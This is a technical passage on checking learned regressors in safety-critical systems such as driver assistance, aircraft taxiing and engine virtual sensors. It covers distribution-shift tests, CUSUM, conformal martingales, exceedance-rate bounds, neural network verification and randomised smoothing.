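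NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. The conditions of concern include glare and airborne obscurants. Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, and concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

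These crashes don't show how often the monitor detects a problem, because the document doesn't count the occasions when the monitor warned drivers in time. They do show that an alarm's timing matters as much as whether it occurs. At 100 km/h, a car travels 103 m in the 3.7 seconds that 37 successive alarms would take. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. The investigation was still open at that date, and the letter describes the failure to detect degradation and warn the driver as an alleged defect.

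## Detecting a shift from a stream of inputs

A change that is too small to notice in one input can be obvious in the average of many. In the two-sensor comparison, an offset of 0.3 raised an alarm only 19% of the time, because the difference between the readings has a noise spread of 0.14. The average of ten independent differences has a spread of 0.045, so the same offset is almost seven times the spread. Many inputs also reveal changes in how often a condition occurs. If one training image in a thousand is foggy, 20 foggy images in a random sample of 100 are evidence of a shift, while a single foggy image is not.

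### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test compares recent inputs with a reference sample, such as the training inputs. It calculates the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one channel. Let $F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the share of readings in each sample that are at most $x$. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

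$$D=\max_x|F_{\text{ref}}(x)-F_{\text{new}}(x)|.$$

With $n$ readings per sample, a threshold of about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the readings are normally distributed and their mean shifts by half a standard deviation, the true gap is 0.197. The threshold falls to that value at about 95 readings per sample, which is a rough guide to the sample size the test needs.

Testing many channels requires a correction. If a developer tests 50 independent channels at 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so the developer tests each channel at 0.1%. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, even if the channels are correlated. The stricter threshold, $1.95\sqrt{2/n}$, raises the sample size needed to detect the same shift from about 95 to about 195.

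Testing channels separately misses changes in the relation between them. Suppose two sensors have a correlation of 0.9 in training and a fault makes them independent, while the distribution of each sensor's readings stays the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs, using a kernel $k$ that measures the similarity of two inputs:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(u,u')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,u)].$$

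Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent reference inputs, and $u$ and $u'$ are independent recent ones. If the distributions are the same, the three averages cancel. With a Gaussian kernel one standard deviation wide, the lost correlation gives an $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ of about 0.05, roughly what a mean shift of half a standard deviation on a single channel would give. To set the threshold, a developer can pool the two samples, split the pool at random many times and take the $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ value that only 5% of the splits exceed.

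Both tests need a batch of inputs, and running them repeatedly causes more false alarms. A test at the 5% significance level, run on fresh data every ten seconds, gives a false alarm about every 200 seconds on average. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) see no obvious way to run such tests continuously without losing the false-alarm guarantee or much of the tests' statistical efficiency.

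### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, updates a running total after every input. Let $z_t$ be a reading's deviation from its normal mean, in units of the noise spread. The total starts at zero and follows

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-k),$$

and the test raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ keeps the total near zero in normal operation, and developers usually set it to half the shift they want to detect. A second total with $-z_t$ catches decreases.

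With an allowance of 0.25 and a threshold of 8, a mean shift of 0.5 raises the total by 0.25 per sample on average. The test therefore detects the shift after about $8/0.25=32$ independent samples. At ten samples a second this takes 3.2 seconds, during which an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s covers 16 m.

A faster vehicle leaves less time to detect a shift. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a simulated emergency brake in which a network estimates the distance to a stopped car from 20 camera images a second. In one run, the braking car started 97.56 m away at 26.9 m/s and stopped after 7.00 seconds, 1.98 m short of the other car. At that image rate, 32 samples take 1.6 seconds, in which a car moving at the initial speed would travel 43 m, almost half the starting distance.

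These settings would also cause frequent false alarms. For independent, normally distributed readings, a standard approximation for the mean number of samples before an alarm is

$$\frac{e^{-2\Delta b}+2\Delta b-1}{2\Delta^2},\qquad b=h+1.17,$$

where $\Delta$ is the mean shift minus the allowance. Without a shift, $\Delta=-0.25$ and the formula gives about 740 samples.

| Threshold | Mean time to a false alarm | Mean delay for a shift of 0.5 |
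|---|---|---|
| 8 | 74 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| 15 | 43 minutes | 5.7 seconds |
| 29.5 | 1,000 hours | 11.5 seconds |

*Calculated for one running total, an allowance of 0.25 and ten independent samples a second.*

Making false alarms almost 50,000 times rarer only quadruples the detection delay. For the emergency brake, however, the highest threshold would delay detection by 5.7 seconds, most of the braking time, even at 20 images a second.

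The test detects slow drift much sooner than the check on single comparisons. In the two-sensor example, where the drift is 0.01 units per hour, the test with the threshold of 29.5 would usually detect it within about three hours, when the model $5a-4b$ is wrong by at most 0.15. The check on single comparisons took about 42 hours, by which time the error was 2.1.

All these delays assume independent samples. If successive camera frames provide only one effectively independent sample a second, a delay of 32 samples lasts 32 seconds. CUSUM also requires knowing what normal readings look like. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out that the classical test makes strong assumptions about the distributions before and after the change.

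### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale replaces those assumptions with exchangeability, the condition behind conformal prediction. It treats the stream as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed:

1. Give each new input a score, such as its distance from the nearest training example.
2. Calculate a p-value $p$, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high, with ties broken at random.
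3. Multiply the capital, which starts at 1, by a betting function $f(p)$ whose average between 0 and 1 is 1.
4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches a threshold $c$.

One betting function is $f(p)=0.5/\sqrt p$. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the capital from 1 to 125.

Without a shift, every rank is equally likely, so no betting strategy gains on average. The capital is then a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. Ville's inequality implies that the probability of the capital ever reaching $c$ is at most $1/c$. With a threshold of 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the whole life of the stream. CUSUM gives only a mean time to a false alarm.

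In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) tested the method on models that predict wine quality. They trained the models on white wines, then gave them red ones. When the score was the signed prediction error, which requires true values, the median delay in detecting the shift was 55 to 156 wines, depending on the model. With the absolute error, it was 88 to 720. The sign helps because a shift often pushes a regressor's errors mostly in one direction.

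The capital shrinks while the distribution stays the same, so the method becomes slow to detect late changes. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the median capital after a million observations was $10^{-1720}$. They therefore also raise an alarm when the capital has grown by a factor of $c$ since any earlier point. This guarantees a mean time to a false alarm of at least $c$ observations, but individual false alarms can come much earlier. In a closely related procedure with $c$ set to a million, a quarter of the simulated false alarms came within 320,000 observations.

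Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the delay of these procedures can grow with the square root of the guaranteed mean time $\gamma$. They restart the betting at every observation and combine the results, which reduces the delay to about $\ln\gamma/\mathrm{KL}$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily the new distribution can be distinguished from the old. For normal readings whose mean shifts by half a standard deviation, KL is 0.125.

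With a mean time of 36 million samples, or 1,000 hours at ten samples a second, the formula gives about 139 samples, or roughly 14 seconds. The square root of 36 million is 6,000, which corresponds to ten minutes. However, the formula is a limiting result for independent observations. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software that includes a restarted version.

Correlated inputs invalidate the guarantee. The emergency-braking study notes that the capital grows steadily on successive camera frames even when they resemble the training data. To counter this, it uses only a short window of recent frames, but it acknowledges that the p-values may still not be independent or uniform. A developer then has to choose the threshold from test data, without the 1% bound.

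### Recency prediction on a taxiing aircraft

Luo and colleagues reduce the correlation between images by taking one random image from each taxi run. Their method, recency prediction, trains a small network to tell which of two images is more recent. After each run, the network compares the new image with an old one held back from its training. If the images are exchangeable, the network is right half the time, however it was trained. The new image then joins the training data, so the network can learn changes that appear only in use.

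Each right answer multiplies the capital by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. The alarm threshold is 100, which again limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%. Reaching it takes at least 13 runs, because twelve right answers in a row raise the capital only to 95.

Luo and colleagues tested the method in a flight simulator. The older images came from runs between 8 am and 5 pm, and the new ones came from evening runs, in time order. They recorded these images while the controller used the aircraft's true position, so the monitor couldn't simply detect that the aircraft had left the runway. For comparison, they ran two conformal martingales based on the distance to the nearest earlier example.

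| | Recency prediction | Martingale on raw images | Martingale on network features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean delay in the evening | 14.45 runs | 161.18 runs | 37.44 runs |
| Mean time of the alarm | 5:12 pm | 7:25 pm | 5:30 pm |
| Shifts missed in 100 trials | 0 | 34 | 1 |
| False alarms in 300 trials without a shift | 2 | 2 | 1 |

*Results from Luo and colleagues' taxiing simulations.*

In a separate simulation, a version of TaxiNet trained on morning images steered the aircraft and consistently failed after about 6:20 pm. Recency prediction therefore gave 68 minutes' warning. That margin depends on the traffic. The simulation had 361 evening runs in five hours, or one every 50 seconds. At an airport with a run every ten minutes, the alarm would come no earlier than 7 pm, after the failures begin, even with 13 right answers in a row.

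For the other shift, Luo and colleagues tilted the camera slightly, as if something had knocked it. The method detected the change in all 100 trials, after 21.8 runs on average, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials with the camera in place. But TaxiNet consistently failed with the tilted camera, and the experiment doesn't show an alarm before the failure. Because the fault is sudden, an alarm after 22 runs would probably come too late.

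Luo and colleagues intend the method for gradual changes between runs and suggest that a fleet could collect samples faster. A fleet would help detect nightfall, which affects every aircraft, but not a displaced camera on one aircraft. In a test of gradual damage, the researchers covered a little more of a real robot's docking target after each attempt. The method raised an alarm at attempt 21, before the robot failed at attempt 30.

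### Changes that inputs cannot show

A test on inputs cannot detect a change in the relation between input and target if the distribution of the inputs stays the same. Any score calculated from the inputs then has the same distribution before and after the change, so the test raises an alarm no more often than it would without the change. One example is a worn fuel injector that passes more fuel at the same sensor readings. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) simulates another, in which ten inputs keep the same normal distribution while the average target rises by 1.0 at every input value. The predictions of a regressor fitted to the old data are then too low by 1.0 everywhere.

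A sensor fault can be hidden in the same way. If a thermometer reads 5 °C too high in weather that is 5 °C colder than in training, its readings look the same as they did in training.

Only true values can reveal such changes, and the delay depends on where they come from.

| Source of true values | Example | Time to obtain 32 values |
|---|---|---|
| Reference sensor | A second instrument, read once a minute | About half an hour |
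| Later measurement | Daily forecasts, each checked three days later | About five weeks |
| Periodic calibration | 32 readings on a test bench every six months | Up to six months |

*Illustrative schedules. With the threshold of 8, CUSUM needs about 32 independent errors to detect a bias of half their spread.*

A reference sensor can also drift, so it needs its own calibration. To save money, a developer may obtain true values for only a fraction of the inputs, which slows detection further. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a classifier that sorts users' requests. They turned some of its confident correct outcomes into errors without changing the inputs. A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases.

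A change in a classifier's error rate is hard to detect from a small labelled sample because the sample contains few errors. If the error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, the expected number of errors in 100 labelled cases rises from 5 to 7.5, but chance alone varies that number by about 2. A regression error has a size and a sign, so detecting a constant bias may take fewer true values than detecting a change in a classifier's error rate. A rise in rare exceedances is as hard to detect as a change in a classifier's error rate, because each case counts only as a yes or a no.

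### Whether a detected shift is harmful

A shift in the inputs, like a single unusual input, may or may not affect the error. With enough data, a test will detect even trivial changes. At ten independent samples a second, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs about six and a half hours of data in each sample to detect a mean shift of one hundredth of the noise spread. In the wine experiment, the distance-based score had the shortest median delay, 29 wines, but it would have raised the same alarm if the predictions had stayed accurate. Vovk and colleagues note that a test based on prediction errors does not respond to a covariate shift that the model handles well, which is appropriate because the model then needs no retraining.

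Without true values, a developer must make assumptions to estimate the new error. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), which covers both regression and classification, states that the new targets cannot be predicted meaningfully without some assumption about the kind of shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists several methods for estimating the error, most developed for classifiers. Importance weighting, which gave the error estimate of 0.85 m in the dusk example, assumes that the relation between input and target has not changed. Another method trains a model to predict performance from shifts simulated at design time, so it depends on those simulations resembling the real shift.

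Other methods use the model's confidence. For a regressor that outputs a variance, the average of $\sigma^2(x)$ over the new inputs estimates the mean squared error if the variances are still right. In Lawal and colleagues' engineering benchmark, the ensemble's intervals were far too narrow under hard shift, so an error estimate based on its variances would probably have been too low when the developer needed a warning.

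*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares two methods, AC and POT, for estimating a classifier's error rate. AC generally became less accurate as the distribution of predicted labels shifted. POT uses the label distribution from training as a fixed reference, and most of its estimates were within 0.1 of the true error rate. An uncertainty of 0.1 is still large for a safety requirement, and the fixed reference could make POT's estimates misleading if the true mix of targets changes.

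A few true values can test the assumption behind an importance-weighted error estimate. If importance weighting predicts a mean error of 0.85 m at dusk, but 30 independent measurements give a mean error of 1.6 m with a standard error of 0.2 m, the new mix of daylight and dusk doesn't explain the error. The developer should then look for a changed sensor, a changed target relation or a condition the weights left out.

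## Evidence before deployment that errors stay within a limit

A safety requirement for a learned regressor needs an error limit in physical units, a maximum rate at which errors may exceed it, and the conditions in which both apply. For a taxiing aircraft, the requirement might be that the estimated offset from the centreline is wrong by more than 0.8 m in at most 1 in 10,000 images. It might apply in daylight and at dusk, when the aircraft is within 10 m of the centreline and its heading is within 15° of the centreline's direction.

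The 0.8 m error limit follows from the control loop, where constant errors of 0.8 m and 1° put the aircraft 1.39 m from the centreline, just inside Boeing's limit of 1.5 m. The 10 m and 15° ranges come from *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022). Valentin expects a model to reject inputs outside these ranges rather than generalise to those inputs.

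How exceedances are spread over time also matters. At ten images a second, 1 in 10,000 images amounts to 36 exceedances in ten hours of taxiing. These could be isolated images, which the loop would largely filter out, or one unbroken stretch of 3.6 seconds, in which the aircraft covers 18 m. To exclude the long stretch, a developer can instead limit the share of taxi runs in which the error stays above 0.8 m for more than a second.

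Before deployment, a developer can count exceedances in tests or prove mathematically that the output stays within a range.

### Exceedance rates for each condition

Since an average error can't support such a requirement, a developer needs a table of exceedance rates for each condition.

| Condition | Independent trials | Exceedances | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, dry runway | 30,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.010% |
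| Daylight, wet runway | 3,000 | 1 | 0.033% | 0.16% |
| Dusk, dry runway | 1,000 | 2 | 0.20% | 0.63% |
| Dusk, wet runway | 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| Fog | 0 | – | – | 100% |
| All trials | 34,100 | 3 | 0.009% | 0.023% |

*Illustrative counts for an error limit of 0.8 m.*

The upper bound is the exceedance rate above which a test result this good would occur less than 5% of the time.

The observed exceedance rate over all trials is 0.009%, below the permitted 0.01%, but only the first condition has enough evidence to meet the requirement. The trials on a wet runway at dusk had no exceedances, yet the true rate there could still be 3%. If a tenth of an airport's traffic taxis in those conditions, they alone could produce an overall exceedance rate of 0.3%, 30 times the permitted rate.

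Each bound holds with 95% confidence on its own. To be 95% confident that the bounds for all four tested conditions hold together, a developer can calculate each one at 98.75% confidence, which raises the bounds by about 30% to 45%.

### How many trials a low rate takes

If the true exceedance rate is $p$, the probability of no exceedance in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability is 5%:

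$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without an exceedance. One exceedance raises the number required to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. A conformal interval with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 needed only 9,999 calibration examples, because its guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Requiring 95% confidence in the result from one particular set triples that number.

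Even a good regressor will often fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an exceedance. For a 90% chance, its true rate has to be about 1 in 284,000.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence. Suppose a developer retrains after every failed test and tests again on 30,000 fresh cases, but the true failure rate stays at 1 in 10,000. Each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 14 attempts passes is 51%. Reusing the same test cases would be worse, because the developer could fit the model to them.

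Counting how often errors exceed the limit requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Assuming a shape might reduce the number of trials needed, but the estimated exceedance rate then depends on the shape chosen. If errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the limit of 0.8 m is four standard deviations from the mean. A normal distribution then gives an exceedance rate of about 1 in 16,000. A Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation gives about 1 in 280, because it has more large errors.

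It also needs far fewer trials than a method that estimates the whole error distribution. Estimating every probability to within 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence would take more than 180 million runs with the inequality used for SAVER's 381 taxi runs.

### Why video frames are not independent trials

A camera that records ten images a second produces 30,000 images in 50 minutes, but these are not 30,000 independent trials. Successive images show almost the same scene, so whatever causes a large error in one will probably cause a large error in the next.

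Suppose a developer records 100 taxi runs of 30 seconds each, 30,000 images in total, and finds no error above the limit. Treating the images as independent gives an upper bound of 0.01% on the share of images with such errors. But if a wet surface or a low sun usually causes these errors, they last for the whole run. The share of images with errors above the limit then equals the share of runs with them, which could be as high as 3%.

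Weaker dependence also raises the bound substantially. If exceedances in any two images from the same run have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 images provide about as much information as five independent ones. This reduces the effective sample size to about 490 and gives a bound of roughly 0.6%. A test without exceedances can't measure that correlation, so counting each run as one trial is the cautious choice. Collecting 30,000 trials would then take 250 hours of taxiing. Runs on the same day may also share weather, which would further reduce the number of independent trials.

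Simulation makes it practical to run many independent trials. Fremont and colleagues ran more than 4,000 with TaxiNet, drawing new conditions at random for each. If the aircraft had stayed on the runway in every run, the upper bound on the probability of leaving it would have been about 0.075%. That bound would apply only to the simulator and the range of weather and times they sampled.

No number of trials gives a bound for conditions outside the sample. If a fraction $q$ of the operation takes place in such conditions, the overall exceedance rate can be as high as

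$$(1-q)\,p_{\text{bound}}+q,$$

because every output there could be an exceedance. With $p_{\text{bound}}=0.01\%$ and $q=0.1\%$, the total is 0.11%, eleven times the permitted rate. Developers can add some missing conditions by injecting simulated sensor faults into recorded data, but they first have to think of them.

### Proving the output range of a network

Network verification replaces a finite sample of inputs with a whole set. Let $x$ be a tested input, and let $r_i$ be the largest error that the developer assumes for reading $i$. A successful proof establishes that

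$$\ell\le f(x')\le u\quad\text{for every }x'\text{ with }|x'_i-x_i|\le r_i\text{ for all }i.$$

Suppose a proof shows that the regressor's output stays between $\ell$ and $u$ for every input in a set of possible sensor readings for a test example. If the example's true value is $y$, the error for every input in the set is at most $\max(|\ell-y|,|u-y|)$. This assumes that the readings differ only because of sensor error, since a change in the physical state would also change $y$. The proof doesn't apply to readings outside the set, and every other test example needs its own proof.

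The simplest method is interval propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value of each unit, one layer at a time. Consider a network with two readings, $a$ and $b$, and two hidden units:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,a+b),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,a-b),\qquad f=h_1-h_2.$$

At $a=b=1$ the output is 2, and suppose this is also the true value. If each reading can be wrong by 0.1, both lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The calculation has three steps:

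1. The sum $a+b$ lies between 1.8 and 2.2, so $h_1$ does too.
2. The difference $a-b$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The unit replaces negative values with zero, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The output is at least $1.8-0.2=1.6$ and at most $2.2-0=2.2$.

The output cannot actually reach the lower end, 1.6. That would require $h_1$ to be 1.8, which happens only when both readings are 0.9, and $h_2$ to be 0.2, which happens only when $a=1.1$ and $b=0.9$. Interval propagation does not account for both units depending on the same readings, and in deep networks the resulting looseness usually grows from layer to layer.

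A linear relaxation keeps track of part of this dependence. Between −0.2 and 0.2, the function $\max(0,z)$ never rises above the straight line $0.5z+0.1$. Using this line as an upper bound for $h_2$ gives

$$f\ge(a+b)-0.5(a-b)-0.1=0.5a+1.5b-0.1\ge1.7.$$

A complete solver finds the exact range by handling each side of the kink separately. If $a\ge b$, the output is $2b$, and otherwise it is $a+b$. Both expressions lie between 1.8 and 2.2.

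| Method | Proved output range | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Linear relaxation | 1.7 to 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Complete solver | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.2 |

If the error limit were 0.25, only the complete solver would prove that the network meets it. The other two methods' bounds would be too loose to show whether it does.

With enough time, a complete solver always finds either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the set that breaks the limit. The difficulty is that each unit that could be on either side of its kink doubles the number of cases, so 30 such units give more than a billion. Branch-and-bound solvers avoid checking most cases individually by calculating relaxed bounds for a group of cases and splitting the group only if those bounds are inconclusive.

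### The fuel-injection virtual sensor

Wong and colleagues applied these methods to regression in 2020, using the virtual sensor that estimates how much fuel enters an engine. The network had to fit on an engine controller, so it has a single hidden layer of 32 ReLU units. Its inputs are a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another. Based on the noise they observed, they assumed each reading in the series could be wrong by up to 1% of the normalised range and the single reading by up to 0.1%.

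For each of the 1,000 test examples, two methods searched for the readings within these limits that caused the largest error. A gradient-based search changed the readings step by step to increase the error. It may miss the worst readings, so it can underestimate the largest error. A complete solver calculated the exact worst case, taking 15 to 20 minutes for the whole test set.

| Training method | No added noise | Random noise | Gradient search | Exact worst case |
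|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.6% | 8.8% | 43.9% | 45.6% |
| With random noise | 6.8% | 7.9% | 33.4% | 35.1% |
| Robust | 10.8% | 10.9% | 16.4% | 16.5% |
| Robust for large quantities only | 6.5% | 8.2% | 34.3% | 35.6% |

*Mean relative error over all fuel quantities in Wong and colleagues' tests.*

Testing the standard network with random noise would have shown little about its worst case, because independent errors partly cancel and an offset shared by many readings does not. A proof over the whole set covers every pattern of errors of the permitted size, including such an offset.

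Robust training minimises the worst error that a relaxation allows, $\max\bigl((\ell-y)^2,(u-y)^2\bigr)$, instead of the ordinary squared error. It reduced the worst case by almost two thirds but made the network less accurate on unperturbed data. Large fuel quantities typically matter more in this engine, so Wong and colleagues also trained a network with the ordinary loss over the full range and the robust loss only for quantities between 60% and 100% of the maximum.

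In that upper range, the network has a relative error of about 3% on unperturbed data and a proven limit of 10.69% under the assumed noise, compared with 2.7% and 17.78% under standard training. The improvement doesn't extend to the lowest fifth of the range, where the targeted network's exact worst-case error is 107%.

The 10.69% is an average of the worst-case errors for individual examples, so some predictions can be further off. The averages for the two halves of the upper range are 11.97% and 9.03%, so some examples must have a worst-case error above 10.69%. Checking a requirement with a fixed error limit would instead require knowing the share of examples whose worst-case error exceeds that limit.

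### What verification tools handled in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition runs verification tools on a common set of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several regression tasks.

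| Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Estimates for databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
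| Taxiing controller with generated images | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |

*Results of α,β-CROWN, the tool that came first, in Ladner and colleagues' competition.*

α,β-CROWN combines linear relaxations, calculated on a graphics processor, with branch and bound. These networks are far larger than the fuel-injection sensor, but parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty. The vehicle-distance network has up to 68 million parameters and only five varying inputs: the requested distance and four numbers that control the scene. An image generator turns these into a picture, and a second network estimates the distance from it.

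The taxiing problem also includes an image generator from Katz and colleagues' work on TaxiNet. Its four inputs are the aircraft's offset, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. With so few inputs, a proof can cover every position in a region, not only those close to a test image. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

Collins Aerospace proposed the remaining-life problems, which predict how long a degrading component will last from a series of sensor readings. The robustness properties change only 2 to 16 of the 400 to 800 inputs, by 5% to 40%. A sensor offset would usually change every reading from that sensor, which could be more than 16 inputs.

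In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters and millions of neurons, some of them for changes to a single pixel. A few thousand neurons is therefore not a general limit on verification, although *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that larger networks are intractable and proposes statistical certification instead. The paper's argument still holds for the worst case, because verification is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. α,β-CROWN solved only 63% of a set of 60 problems chosen to cover a range of difficulty for classifiers trained to be robust.

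The high success rates also don't predict how well a tool will do on a new regressor, because participants voted on which problems to include in the main track and could tune their tools to those problems.

A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produces it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or omitted a required counterexample in the main track. α,β-CROWN did so once, on a set of problems whose designers had hidden counterexamples to test the tools. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its calculations, so a result very close to the limit may depend on the software that runs the network. A developer can repeat the proof with a second tool and leave a margin larger than the rounding error. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that others can check.

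### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a bound for networks that are too large for a complete solver. It doesn't analyse the network's layers. Instead, it replaces the regressor $f$ with its average output under added noise,

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(x+e)],\qquad e\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I),$$

and the developer deploys $g$. A small change in the input hardly changes the distribution of noisy inputs, so it can't change their average output by much.

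To turn this into a bound, let $C$ be the variance of the noisy outputs at an input $z$. Suppose the input changes by a vector $\delta$ of length at most $R$, and let $p_z$ and $p_{z+\delta}$ be the densities of the noisy inputs before and after the change. Then

$$g(z+\delta)-g(z)=\mathbb{E}_{p_z}\left[\bigl(f(x)-g(z)\bigr)\left(\frac{p_{z+\delta}(x)}{p_z(x)}-1\right)\right].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the two factors' standard deviations. The first is $\sqrt C$ and the second is at most $\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2}-1}$. Setting the product equal to a permitted shift $\epsilon$ gives the certified radius, which is the largest change for which the bound holds:

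$$R=\sigma\sqrt{\ln\left(1+\frac{\epsilon^2}{C}\right)}.$$

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, derive this formula and a tighter one that also uses the length $G$ of the gradient of $g$. The largest possible shift is then

$$\sqrt{C-\sigma^2G^2}\,\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2}-1-R^2/\sigma^2}+RG.$$

Suppose the noise has $\sigma=0.5$, the noisy outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and the permitted shift is 0.1 m. The first formula gives a radius of 0.24. If the gradient is 0.1 m per unit of input, the second gives 0.33.

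An older approach uses the median of the noisy outputs instead of the mean. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced it because standard mean smoothing fails for regression, where a few extreme outputs can move the mean by any amount unless the outputs or their variance are limited. The median's guarantee follows from a limit on how fast any probability can change under Gaussian noise, which *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) restates. After an input change of length $R$, the new median lies between the $\Phi(-R/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(R/\sigma)$ percentiles of the original noisy outputs, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For $R=\sigma/2$, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles.

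Zhang and Frank tested their method on two image tasks, using the known output range as a further constraint. For estimating the rotation of a handwritten digit, with a permitted shift of 10°, their mean certified radius was 0.210. An earlier method, α-smoothing, reached 0.120 and gave no certificate for 6 of 100 images. For estimating a person's age from a photograph, with a permitted shift of six years, their mean radius was 2.152. α-smoothing reached 0.817 and gave no certificate for 59 of 100 images.

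The radius measures the combined change in all inputs, so when every input changes, it covers only a small change in each. The photographs had 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 inputs. Changing all of them by $s$, as a uniform change in brightness does, gives a combined change of $s\sqrt{12{,}288}\approx111s$. The mean radius of 2.152 therefore covers a brightness change of about 2% of the full range, far less than the difference between noon and dusk.

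The certificate also leaves out any error the smoothed model already has, because it limits only how far the prediction can move. If the smoothed model is already wrong by 4° and its prediction can move by 10°, its error can reach 14°. The averaging adds to the error wherever $f$ curves, for the same reason that sensor noise does.

The bound is probabilistic because a developer has to estimate $C$ and $G$ from a finite number of noisy copies. Zhang and Frank used 5,000 copies of each photograph and a confidence level of 90%. Their confidence intervals assume that the estimates are normally distributed, which is only approximately true for a finite sample. In a check on 100 digit images, a gradient-based search found a harmful change inside the certified radius for two of them. For most of the others, the smallest harmful change it found was two to five times the certified radius. At 90% confidence,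 each certificate could be wrong with a probability of up to 10%, so a developer who needs an exceedance rate of 1 in 10,000 would have to use a much higher confidence level.

### Comparing proofs and tests on real faults and shifts

Tests on recorded data include the glare, dirt and wear that occurred during recording, even if nobody could describe them in a formula, but they cover only a finite number of cases. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, including combinations that no test would find by chance. The developer has to define that set of inputs in advance, for example by allowing each reading to be wrong by up to 1% of its full range.

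| Fault | Inside the set? |
|---|---|
| Constant offset of 0.5% of the range | Yes |
| Drift of 0.1% of the range per week | For the first ten weeks |
| Gain 5% too low | Only for true values up to 20% of the range |
| Stuck reading | Only while the true value stays within 1% of it |
| Single spike of 20% of the range | No |

Enlarging the set to cover the spike would allow errors of 20% in every reading at once, and the proved range would often be too wide to use. A better choice is a set that contains only the readings the fault could produce. In the small network above, if only sensor $a$ has an offset of up to 0.5, the output lies between 1.5 and 2.0, compared with 1.0 to 3.0 if both readings could vary independently by up to 0.5. A developer can encode the fault by adding a layer in front of the network to convert the size of the offset into the altered readings.

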